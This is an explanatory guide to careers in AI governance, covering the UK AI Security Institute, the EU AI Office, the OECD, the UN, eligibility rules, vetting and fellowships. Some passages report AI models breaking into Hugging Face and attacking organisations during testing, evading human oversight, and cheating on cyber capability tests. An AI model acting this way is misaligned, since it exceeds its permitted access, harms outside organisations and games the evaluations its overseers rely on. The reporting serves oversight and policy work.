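# How people enter AI governance work in London, Brussels and other policy centres outside the United States

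## The employers and the kinds of job they offer

AI governance means setting rules for artificial intelligence, finding out what AI systems can do, and making sure the companies that build them follow the rules. Governments outside the United States began hiring for it in earnest after November 2023, when the United Kingdom launched what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) at a summit at Bletchley Park. In January 2024 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, created its AI Office to oversee the EU's AI Act. Other employers include national regulators and testing institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations, think tanks and charities.

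Much of the work concerns general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose most advanced models may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists several of these risks: nuclear, chemical or biological disasters, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and damage to their fundamental rights.

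### Four examples of the work

**Testing a model for dangerous capabilities.** A tester at the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what a model could do for an attacker, or on its own. In a cyber test, as AISI describes it, the model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, inside a simulated computer environment by carrying out a chain of hacking steps, such as reverse-engineering a program. Results vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task. In one 2026 comparison, AISI used 70 tasks, allowed five attempts at each and capped the length of every attempt. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. Officials can use the latest gap to judge how long defenders have before a hacking ability becomes freely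 available, although AISI warns that it does not predict the next one.

A high score can also mean that the model cheated, so staff read the transcripts by hand before they publish. They also have to keep building harder tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which AISI's cyber team released on 1 December, covers a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures underlying ability, not what a member of the public would get. AISI also studies whether models behave as their makers intend and how models might sway people's views, which calls for rather different training from cyber work.

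**Investigating a company under the AI Act.** In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, asking for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In early December its staff were still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings looked possible that month or in January. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests, so officials face the hard legal question of whether the Act covers a failure to assess risk inside a laboratory at all. They also need colleagues with enough technical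 knowledge to judge whether a company's account of an incident is complete.

**Drafting advice for a minister.** A British policy official typically writes a short paper that sets out a problem, the options, the cost and legal risk of each, and a recommendation, which the minister then accepts, changes or rejects. In October, for example, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. They also wanted a way to identify and report near misses. Officials then have to work out what counts as a near miss, who must report it, to whom and how soon, and test their answer with members of parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to comply. Such advice normally stays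 private, but at the end of November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, publicly addressed the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Some employers hire people to prepare international reports. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it, about a hundred experts contributed, and a secretariat at AISI ran the process. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. Staff on such a project recruit writers, check claims against the underlying research, circulate drafts and make sure the writers deal with comments. The report summarises evidence without recommending policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support the same text. Writing for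 these readers takes a skill closer to editing than to research.

### What each employer can do

AISI does research and gives advice. It doesn't issue licences, and it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Companies give it early access voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

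Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, and the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how its staff work with companies to strengthen safeguards after a test. AISI also sits close to the top of government. Under the *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, it moves to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, while ministers break up its former home, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's careers page still named the old department in November. In mid-2026, the institute reported having more than 100 technical staff. It is not weak, but its staff have no fallback when a company refuses, so the job depends a good deal on keeping the trust of the firms whose products they test.

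The AI Office can compel. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, set out the powers article by article:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information from a company.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It can do this when the documents do not settle the matter, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, raises an alert.
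- Article 93 lets it require a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk and, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also interview a company's staff, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). A draft procedural regulation, which the law firm CMS summarised, would specify that access for an evaluation may include a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and the infrastructure it runs on.

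Staff at the AI Office probably don't use formal enforcement powers on most days. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". Staff use these to question a company about how it assesses and reduces risk, and formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough. Cases are also likely to be slow. Christoph compared the office with the Commission teams that enforce the EU's law on large online platforms, whose early proceedings produced no fines in their first year. Some staff don't work on enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, health and innovation alongside those for safety and compliance. Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of about 140 staff worked on AI safety in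 mid-2026.

National authorities in the EU's member states enforce other parts of the Act, including many of the rules on banned practices and on labelling AI-generated content. Guides for applicants cover jobs at these authorities much less than those in Brussels, though the jobs carry legal powers of their own.

International organisations have to work by agreement. The OECD, based in Paris, adopted AI principles in 2019 that governments follow voluntarily, and its analysts keep a catalogue of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, which includes the entry *EU AI Office* (2026). The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments in 2025. Neither organisation can inspect or fine a developer. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries had called for an international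 body to monitor AI safety, and that the EU backed them while the United States resisted international regulation. If that body is created, it will need staff with the skills that AISI and the AI Office already compete for.

Think tanks and charities hold no public power, and their staff try to influence the people who do. For instance, the Future of Life Institute, a charity, publishes Uuk's newsletter, which covers the Act every two weeks. Research can quickly turn into lobbying. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, and Christoph cited it in May 2026. By September, eight think tanks had put the same number in an open letter to the Commission, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Authors at such organisations can criticise a government openly, which officials cannot,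 but they cannot see companies' confidential documents.

### Forms of employment

People working in the same office may have quite different contracts. The AI Security Institute, for example, mentions full-time employees, secondments and consulting contracts on its careers page, and warns that benefits may differ between them. The type of contract matters to applicants because it determines which selection rules apply.

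| Form | Who may apply | Speed of hiring | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | People who meet the nationality and other rules and succeed in a competition | Usually slowest | No fixed end |
| Fixed-term employee | People who fit a particular post or grade, often specialists | Usually faster | Until the contract ends, with limits on renewal |
| Secondee | Staff whose present employer agrees to lend them | Depends on both employers | An agreed period, then a return |
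| Political adviser | Whoever the politician chooses, subject to checks | Can be very fast | Rarely longer than the politician's own term |
| Consultant | People or firms able to win a contract | Depends on purchasing rules | Until the task ends |
| Fellow | People whom a programme selects | Follows the programme's calendar | Often a few months to two years |

Permanent posts are slow to fill because permanent officials may serve governments of every party for decades, so the law tries to keep favouritism out of their selection. British civil servants must normally be chosen on merit in a fair and open competition. An appointment by exception, which lawfully skips the full competition, brings a specialist in sooner but usually has a time limit. The EU has a similar trade-off. Permanent officials go through EU-wide competitions, while the Commission can hire temporary agents and contract agents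 for fixed periods outside them. Temporary agents usually hold higher grades than contract agents. The Commission also takes seconded national experts, but they are lent by a national administration that continues to employ them, so this route is closed to people outside government.

Politicians choose political advisers they personally trust. In London, a special adviser serves a minister as a temporary civil servant and loses the post when the minister leaves office. The Brussels equivalent is a job in a cabinet, the personal office of a European Commissioner. Advisers in these posts can have far more influence than junior officials, but they can lose their jobs suddenly.

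Outside funders often pay for fellows to work inside government. Horton (2025), in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*, described a scheme that offered AI experts 12 months in a government team building tools for the public sector. Meta, which develops AI models, paid for it through a grant to the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. The department saves on salaries, but the fellow has no claim to a job afterwards. A candidate would also do well to ask what interest the funder has in the work.

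### The talent pipeline

People who run training programmes often use the term "talent pipeline" for the sequence in which someone becomes interested in the field, trains for it, gets a first placement (a paid, fixed period of work at a host organisation), moves into a government post and eventually reaches a senior one. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, advertised on its *Open positions* page for a manager to design programmes and expand a "referral pipeline", on the grounds that finding, developing and placing talent is a pressing problem for the field. GovAI's own training programmes include a three-month fellowship in Washington in the summer of 2027, in which participants carry out a research project under expert guidance. The fellowship is open to beginners and to experienced people from neighbouring fields.

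People can drop out at every step. Someone who is interested may not win a training place, or may be unable to afford one. A trained person may find no organisation to host them. A successful placement may end with no vacancy, or with one that the person's nationality or contract rules out. Once in government, people leave when a fixed term runs out or a company offers more money. These losses compound. In a hypothetical case where half the people left at each of the four steps, about six of every hundred who started would reach a senior post. A funder needs to know where people are leaving before paying to train more of them, because extra training places achieve little if the shortage is of vacancies.

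Turnover also affects AISI's most senior posts. In mid-2026 the institute had an interim director, and its website listed Jade Leung as chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. By the end of November it had two new directors and described Irving as its former chief scientist. Leung had given up her full-time posts for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and had become the institute's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

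Some people skip the early career stages. Leung led a governance team at OpenAI before she joined the government. Alessandro Abate, whom the AI Office appointed as its lead scientific adviser in 2026, came from Oxford, where he was a professor working on the safety and verification of AI systems. For people with that sort of record, the remaining questions are mainly about eligibility, pay and the type of contract.

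## Checking eligibility: citizenship, languages, degrees and vetting

Citizenship is the first thing to check, because skill can't make up for failing a nationality requirement. The AI Office is the strictest of the large employers. Its most recent call for staff, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), was for contract agents to enforce the AI Act and was open only to EU citizens. Applicants also needed thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory level in a second. English is still an official language, so a German with satisfactory English doesn't formally need French.

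AISI is much more open to foreigners, but only for technical jobs. It can hire almost all nationalities for these and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its other staff, including policy staff, must meet the civil service nationality rules, which favour Commonwealth citizens over most Europeans.

The OECD's *Staff Regulations, Rules and Instructions Applicable to Officials of the Organisation* (2025) allow only nationals of member countries to become officials, unless the organisation's Council decides otherwise. The AI team's advertisement *Junior Policy Analysts* (2025), which closed in August 2025, also invited applications from nationals of countries in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body now joined to the OECD's work. India belongs to the Global Partnership on AI but not to the OECD, so this wording allowed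 Indian nationals to apply.

The UN has no general nationality bar for its professional posts, although it tries to recruit from as many countries as possible. It grades these posts from P-1 upwards, and its *Implementation of Staff Rule 3.3 on Salary Policy* (2025) gives the minimum degree and experience for each grade.

| Employer and post | Citizenship | Languages | Degree and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
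| AI Security Institute, technical | Almost all nationalities, with some posts for UK nationals only | None listed | Depends on the advertisement |
| AI Security Institute, non-technical | British, Irish, Commonwealth, and Europeans with settled or similar status | None listed | Depends on the advertisement |
| AI Office, technology specialist (2026) | EU | Two official EU languages | Skills in one or more listed fields |
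| AI Office, legal officer (2026) | EU | Two official EU languages | Law master's and 2 years' relevant practice, or law bachelor's and 3 |
| AI Office, paralegal (2026) | EU | Two official EU languages | Relevant post-secondary diploma and 2 years |
| OECD, junior AI policy analyst (2025) | OECD or Global Partnership on AI member | Fluent English or French, some knowledge of the other | Advanced degree and 2 years of policy analysis |
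| United Nations, P-2 | No general bar | Depends on the advertisement | Master's and 2 years, or bachelor's and 4 |
| United Nations, P-3 | No general bar | Depends on the advertisement | Master's and 5 years, or bachelor's and 7 |
| United Nations, P-4 | No general bar | Depends on the advertisement | Master's and 7 years, or bachelor's and 9 |

The AI Office also requires recruits to have completed any compulsory military service, to supply character references and to pass CAST, the EU's test for contract agents. When they apply, they only need to be registered in the CAST database.

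### The British nationality rules

The Cabinet Office's *Annex A* sets out the nationality rules for the whole civil service. They generally ban employing "aliens", which in law means anyone who is not British, Irish, a Commonwealth citizen or a "British protected person" (a rare status). Irish and Commonwealth citizens can take any post that a department hasn't reserved for UK nationals. Other EU citizens usually need status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which is for Europeans who were living in the UK before free movement ended in December 2020. A French policy analyst who moves to London today therefore can't normally take a policy job at AISI, but a Canadian or Nigerian analyst with the right to work can.

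AISI's careers page lists indefinite leave to remain, the right to live in the UK permanently, as a way to meet the nationality requirement. The Cabinet Office rules are narrower. They accept such leave from Europeans who held it by the end of 2020, but they don't offer it as a route for an American or a Brazilian. Anyone in that position should ask AISI before preparing an application for a non-technical post.

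Reserved posts are open only to UK nationals, including dual nationals. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* says that about 75 per cent of civil service posts are open to Commonwealth and European nationals, which leaves about a quarter reserved. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, says that "relatively few" posts are now reserved, so the older figure may be too high. Neither source gives a figure for AISI, but its share could well be above average because departments may reserve posts that involve intelligence or information whose misuse could damage national security.

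AISI can reserve technical posts for UK nationals too, whatever the general policy. In May 2026 it advertised for a *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* to support its work on chemical and biological risks, and limited the post to UK nationals.

Another exception in the rules may explain how AISI hires American or Chinese engineers. A department can issue an "aliens' certificate" for a particular person if no suitably qualified UK national is available, or if the candidate has exceptional qualifications or experience. The certificate lasts five years, and the minister can issue another if the conditions still apply. Someone whose job depends on a certificate has less security than a British colleague doing the same work, at least until they become a British citizen. Before accepting an offer, candidates may want to ask whether the job would depend on one.

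### UK security vetting

Vetting is a separate hurdle from nationality, and it can stop people who meet every other requirement. The department responsible for a post decides which level it needs. The UK Government's *National security vetting* describes several, of which four matter most here:

- The Baseline Personnel Security Standard applies to every civil servant and is not formally a clearance. The employer checks identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions.
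- The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) is for people who work near public figures at risk of attack, or who handle material that terrorists would value. It adds a security questionnaire, spent convictions and the records of the Security Service, better known as MI5.
- The Security Check (SC) is for long-term, frequent access to material classified as SECRET. It adds a person's credit and financial history.
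- Developed Vetting (DV) is for frequent access to TOP SECRET material without supervision. It adds a full review of personal finances, a detailed interview, and interviews with referees.

Not all AISI posts need vetting. AISI says on its careers page that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and DV at least ten, but its advertisements have often been stricter. For a research post in early 2026, it preferred but did not require eligibility for SC, and gave two years as the typical residence requirement. In June it made SC compulsory for a technical programme manager and said that applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The chemical and biological engineering post had the same five-year condition. In July the same team's *Expression of Interest* for researchers made DV a condition of every appointment.

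The residence periods exist because investigators need records to check. The Welsh Parliament (Senedd), which vets its own recruits, explains in *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) that a short stay is not necessarily a bar, but the checks have to produce enough information to give assurance. The word "normally" in AISI's advertisements may leave some flexibility for the same reason. A candidate who is a few months short has reason to ask the recruiter, but someone eight years short of the DV period is unlikely to get much leeway.

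Applicants don't need to hold a clearance already, because AISI sponsors them through the process. UK Security Vetting may ask about nationality, time spent abroad, foreign connections, money, health and relationships, depending on the level of clearance. Having family overseas does not automatically disqualify an applicant. In posts that require vetting, AISI makes continued employment conditional on keeping the clearance.

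### Degrees that employers require and degrees that people have

Lawyers face the most specific academic requirements. In its 2026 call, the AI Office required legal officers to have a master's degree in law and at least two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's and at least three. The experience had to be in EU digital law, competition law or product safety law, so even ten years of divorce or criminal cases would not count. It also had to include hands-on work on compliance checks, audits or investigations, either at a regulator or advising regulated companies. Candidates also had to know the legal problems that AI and the AI Act raise.

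The same call listed ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who test models for dangerous behaviour, specialists in protecting model weights, social scientists who study AI's effects, and forecasters. It described them almost entirely by their skills and named no degree subject for any of them. Two years earlier, the Commission's 2024 call required a master's in computing, engineering, science or another relevant subject, plus at least one year in a technical job, according to a notice on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. The change should help people who learned about AI safety at work or on their own. It doesn't remove the need for a degree altogether, because the EU's staff rules normally require at least three years of university study for contract agents at this level.

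AISI's careers page sets no minimum degree. The *Expression of Interest* from its chemical and biological team asked for backgrounds in fields such as computational chemistry, biosecurity and research engineering, and welcomed people at a range of seniority levels. It did not present a doctorate as the only way to acquire that expertise, though it is an obvious one.

International organisations care more about formal qualifications, and the UN has detailed rules for counting experience. It normally ignores work done before a first degree. It counts internships at half their length, even full-time ones, so a graduate with a one-year internship is credited with six months of experience. A doctorate can count as two years of work, and at the P-2 grade the UN will consider candidates with a doctorate and no work experience.

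UN posts in AI governance also tend to require experience in running projects. The United Nations' *Programme Management Officer (Head of the AI Governance for Humanity Lab)* (2025) advertised a P-4 post in Valencia that required seven years in project management or administration with a master's degree, and five years managing teams from several disciplines. Experience in AI governance was only "desirable". Other UN advertisements require more subject knowledge. One on UNjobnet required five years' experience, including two in digital cooperation or a field such as AI governance. A contractor's post on UN Channel required three years of researching or advising on emerging technologies and a year of writing about them.

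It is harder to establish which credentials people in these jobs usually have, whether or not the rules require them. Computer science doctorates are common among well-known AI researchers. In Brussels, the College of Europe, a postgraduate school of European studies, has long had a reputation for producing EU officials. But the AI Office's call did not name the college or any other school. The useful extras it listed for technology specialists were knowledge of EU policy, experience of regulatory enforcement, an understanding of audits and a background in law. A master's in European affairs could provide some knowledge of EU policy, but probably not the other three.

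Public biographies suggest that the most senior scientific posts go to academics, such as Abate at the AI Office and Yarin Gal, AISI's former research director, whom its careers page lists as a professor. These biographies are poor evidence of what a junior tester needs, because employers publish them mainly for senior staff, and people with sensitive jobs have good reasons to leave those jobs off LinkedIn. Even a complete list of staff degrees would omit the rejected applicants who had the same degrees. At the AI Office, the list would also partly reflect an old rule, because technology specialists who joined through the 2024 call needed a master's to apply.

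### Three invented candidates

**An Indian machine learning researcher in London** has just finished her doctorate, has lived in the UK for four years and holds only an Indian passport. Her best option is a technical post at AISI, which can hire her and sponsor a visa. She meets the two-year residence period listed on AISI's careers page but is a year short of the five years listed in some of its advertisements. She would have to wait about six more years for any job that needs DV. Reserved posts are closed to her unless she becomes British.

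She can also apply for unreserved policy posts at AISI because India is in the Commonwealth, but AISI's careers page mentions visa sponsorship only for technical roles. The Fast Stream, the civil service's main graduate programme, is less realistic. Its *Nationality Requirements* accept Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, but the starting salary is too low for most new sponsored visas, so she would need another right to work that lasted for the whole programme.

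The AI Office can't employ her under its 2026 call. Her nationality and computer science degree would have been acceptable for the analyst post the OECD advertised in 2025, but she lacks the required two years of policy analysis. Her doctorate could meet the UN's general minimum for P-2, but a particular vacancy may still rule her out. The United Nations' *Associate Programme Management Officer* (2026), for a P-2 post in its digital technologies office, required experience of supporting multi-partner trust funds, which few machine learning researchers will have.

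**A German lawyer with two years' practice** advises technology companies on EU digital law, works in German and English, and has never lived in the UK. He fits the AI Office's legal officer profile closely, provided his cases included the required compliance work. German lawyers usually hold a state examination instead of a master's, so he should check that the Commission treats the two as equivalent. If his examination counted only as a bachelor's, he would need another year of practice. The call closed in September 2026, so if he missed it he will have to wait for the next one.

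In London, AISI could sponsor a German engineer for a technical post, but the lawyer can't take a policy job there without settled status or an aliens' certificate.

He is eligible for the OECD because Germany is a member, and the OECD's analyst advertisement accepted law degrees. But the OECD wanted experience in policy analysis, and two years of advising clients may again not count. The UN offers him two routes that depend on nationality. The Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *UN Young Professionals Programme 2025-26* (2025) lists Germany among the eligible countries for an entry scheme limited to people aged 32 or under, but that round recruited for global communication, not law. Germany's federal employment agency also advertised the United Nations' *JPO in Programme Management (Digital Cooperation & Technology)* (2026), a two-year junior post in New York. A law master's was acceptable,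 but applicants also needed two years of relevant work in international relations, public diplomacy or public relations, which he lacks unless his practice included it.

**A British policy graduate** finished her bachelor's degree in 2026, has always lived in the UK and has no full-time experience. She meets the UK nationality rules and has lived there long enough for any level of vetting, so she can apply for reserved posts. She can also apply to the Fast Stream, including the schemes that take only British citizens, and to the Foreign Office, which requires British citizenship and, in most cases, residence in the UK for two of the previous ten years. Her difficulty at AISI will be competing with people who have already done this kind of work.

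The OECD's analyst post is too senior for her, but it has a programme for people at her stage. Impactpool's *OECD Young Associates Programme 2026–2028 Now Open* says the latest intake required a recent bachelor's degree, good marks, the nationality of a member country, and fluent English or French. The programme excluded anyone who held a master's or doctorate or had enrolled in one. If the next round keeps that rule, starting a master's straight away would make her ineligible, and she would still need two years' experience as well as the master's to qualify for the analyst post. The UK was not on the UN's Young Professionals list for 2025-26. With only a bachelor's degree, she would need two years of relevant work for a P-1 post at the UN and normally four for P-2.

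A candidate with only British citizenship cannot work at the AI Office. If she was born in Northern Ireland or has an Irish parent, she could probably meet the nationality requirement by claiming Irish citizenship, and she could keep her British passport. She would still need a second EU language, which may take longer to learn than Irish citizenship takes to obtain.

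## Getting trained: European AI policy fellowships

Eligible candidates still have to persuade an employer that they can do the job. A recent graduate may know a lot about AI but have no policy experience, while a lawyer or civil servant may have ten years of policy work, none of it about AI. Fellowships try to fill these gaps with a few weeks or months of training. The training is usually free, and fellows are often paid. They learn the subject, write something that an employer can read, and meet people who are hiring. Some also work for a host organisation, so when they apply for jobs they can name a manager who has seen them do similar work.

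A fellowship can't help applicants meet a nationality requirement, and it helps little where a vacancy demands years of experience. A six-month placement, for instance, would provide at most a quarter of the experience that the OECD's 2025 analyst post required. Fellowships should help more with employers that select mainly on skills, as the AI Office did for technology specialists in 2026, and with think tanks, which set their own requirements.

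### The Talos Fellowship, step by step

The Talos Fellowship, formerly the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, especially in Brussels. Talos Network, which runs it, described the selection process in its call for the spring 2026 cohort. Applications closed on 25 October 2025, three months before the course began. Applicants sent a CV and answered short essay questions. Shortlisted applicants did a 90-minute test task and a 30-minute automated interview, and the best of them had a live interview with a staff member. Talos then made its offers, but fellows who wanted a placement might still need to pass an interview with the host.

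Talos required applicants to have finished an undergraduate degree in any subject, though many fellows hold a master's or doctorate. It also strongly preferred EU citizens because of the EU institutions' nationality rules.

The course starts with eight weeks of online study. The spring syllabus began with what advanced AI may soon be able to do and the resulting risks, then compared how the EU, the United States and China regulate it. Later weeks covered the EU's other digital laws, its plans for computing infrastructure, export controls and national security, the influence of standards bodies and companies, and the effects of AI on jobs. Each fellow also wrote a policy brief for publication. The course is good preparation for a policy interview, but it mostly teaches background and would not give a lawyer the hands-on compliance experience that the AI Office required of its legal officers.

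Fellows can fit this stage around other commitments. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) described being one of 20 people chosen from "thousands of applicants" for the spring 2025 cohort and taking part alongside a doctorate.

After the online course, fellows spend a week in Brussels. In 2025 they heard from speakers from the AI Office, from the Commission department it belongs to, and from several campaigning organisations. They practised pitching a policy and attended workshops on how EU laws are made. They also went for drinks in Place du Luxembourg, the square outside the European Parliament where many EU staff spend their Thursday evenings. Socialising like this is useful because people who work in Brussels often know which teams are about to recruit, and newcomers may not.

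Some fellows then take a paid placement of four to six months, which in the spring 2026 round ran between April and October. Most hosts are think tanks and charities, so a typical fellow researches and writes about policy from outside government. Hosts have included the Centre for European Policy Studies, The Future Society and the OECD's AI team. Talos wants more placements inside European governments, but some governments are wary of staff whose pay comes from a single American donor.

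Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* gives an idea of who gets placements. The Brussels think tank took three fellows. One had measured people's resistance to misinformation at the University of Antwerp, and the others came from economics and public policy, and from machine learning. Talos paid for all three, which makes it much easier for a small organisation to try out someone without a track record.

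Talos does not guarantee its fellows a placement. If no host takes a fellow who applied for a placement, Talos moves that person to its training track, which ends after the Brussels week. Applicants with a job are therefore safer waiting for a host's confirmation before they resign.

### The programme for experienced professionals

In 2026 Talos started a separate Policy Leaders Programme. A Talos Network fundraising appeal described it as a fellowship for people with ten or more years' experience, who could move directly into senior posts or found new organisations but find it hard to change jobs in mid-career. The actual entry requirements varied by track, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026). The placement track required at least eight years' experience and offered 12 months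 of paid work at an organisation concerned with AI. The training track required at least twelve and was for senior people who wanted to bring AI into their existing jobs.

The autumn 2026 course ran online from 10 September to 22 October, with a session every Thursday and about ten hours of work a week, so participants could keep working full-time. They also spent a week in Brussels in early October, with their costs reimbursed.

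Placements in Brussels paid a base of €5,000 a month, or €60,000 over a year. The fundraising appeal had put the cost of a 12-month senior placement at €50,000, so donors should probably use the higher figure. Many experienced lawyers or engineers would still be taking a pay cut.

Nobody knows yet whether the programme works better than training younger people. Talos listed this among its uncertainties, but reported that the organisations hosting its fellows see a shortage of senior staff as a major bottleneck. By about August 2026, Talos had completed what it called a strong first pilot. Anyone who began a year-long placement after the October week in Brussels will finish in late 2027 at the earliest, so it will not be clear until then how many stay in the field.

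### How the other programmes differ

Britain's nearest alternatives to Talos are research fellowships. They pay from the first day and require full-time attendance, and fellows finish with a substantial piece of their own work.

Fellows on GovAI's research track spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a question with a supervisor. The result could be a report, a journal article or an opinion piece, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. GovAI also has an applied track for people who would rather run projects, organise events or work in communications. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, AISI was among the organisations that proposed projects for this track in summer 2026. A fellow can therefore do useful work for AISI before applying for a job there.

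ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge with separate streams for AI governance, technical safety and the area between them. Fellows have a weekly hour-long call with an outside mentor, and a research manager at ERA keeps the project on course. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only one entry requirement, being 18 or over, and says that undergraduates with strong project work have won places. Pivotal, in London, has a similar arrangement, but people apply to work with particular mentors. Pivotal says a good match with a mentor can matter more than an applicant's general background.

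BlueDot Impact is a charity that teaches short online courses, and its governance course is the easiest to combine with a job. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* describes six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion in a small group. Participants can finish in six days or spread the work over six weeks. The course doesn't include a research placement, and many of its examples are American.

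| Programme | Length | Pay | Selectivity | Subject | Where alumni have gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos Fellowship | Eight weeks online, a week in Brussels, then four to six months for some | Paid placement | 20 places for "thousands" of applicants, spring 2025 | European AI policy | AI Office, AISI, OECD, think tanks |
| GovAI, London | Three months | £12,000 | 81 fellows from 18,000 applications in 2025, including Washington | AI governance, research or applied | AISI, think tanks, AI companies |
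| ERA, Cambridge | Ten weeks | £10,000 | 30 to 35 places for winter 2027 | AI governance and technical safety | Industry, universities, government |
| Pivotal, London | Nine weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | About 3 per cent accepted | AI safety research, including policy | AISI, GovAI, Google DeepMind, doctorates |
| BlueDot Impact, online | 40 hours | None, but the course is free | No technical qualification needed | Governance of advanced AI | AISI, European Commission, AI companies |

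GovAI and ERA both pay about £1,000 a week. Pivotal pays less but adds £2,000 towards housing for people who don't already live in London. Talos budgets about €20,000 for a six-month junior placement, or roughly €3,300 a month, but some of that may cover costs other than the fellow's pay.

Acceptance rates are low. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 81 fellows in one place and 74 in another, so about one application in 220 to 240 succeeded. Applications had almost doubled in a year, from 9,700. But the first stage of most of these applications takes about an hour, which must attract many people with little chance, and a serious candidate can apply to several programmes. Pivotal advises that applying is usually worth the time for anyone whose background seems a plausible fit.

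The GovAI and ERA winter fellowships both start on 18 January 2027, so nobody can do both, and applications closed in July and September 2026. Someone who decides in December to change career may not begin a full-time fellowship until the following summer, but can take a short BlueDot course in the meantime.

Several programmes offer longer positions. ERA offers top fellows funded research posts of six months or more. Pivotal extends strong projects by up to six months, and it approved about 90 per cent of extensions in the cohort before its summer 2026 call. GovAI has one-year posts for research scholars and supported 15 scholars in 2025. It also lends some staff to the OECD and to the British department that then housed AISI. These secondments are probably the closest that any of the British programmes comes to offering a job in government.

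The best programme for a candidate depends partly on what they already have. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, several leaders of AI safety organisations said that people with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be ready for jobs outside technical research. The German lawyer from the previous section could start with the 40-hour course while keeping his practice, and Talos would suit him well if he then wanted to move to Brussels. The British policy graduate needs a piece of work with her name on it, and without an EU passport she has a better chance at GovAI or ERA. Both can sponsor visas, which matters to the Indian researcher, although her doctorate may already be enough for a technical job at AISI.

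### Testing the outcome figures

Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70 per cent, moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. That is an impressive share given that many people join with no experience in the field, though some of the 58 might have got those jobs without the programme.

The 70 per cent figure comes from Talos's own fundraising appeal, which doesn't define a relevant role or specify how long someone has to stay in one. The appeal names employers such as the AI Office, AISI and RAND Europe but gives no number for each, so the figure doesn't show how many Talos alumni entered government.

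It is also unclear how Talos Network calculated the later figure. In a job advertisement from about August 2026, it said that it had 130 alumni and that over 70 per cent had moved into relevant roles. But the placements for that spring's cohort were due to run until October, so Talos may have left those fellows out of the calculation or counted placements that it pays for itself.

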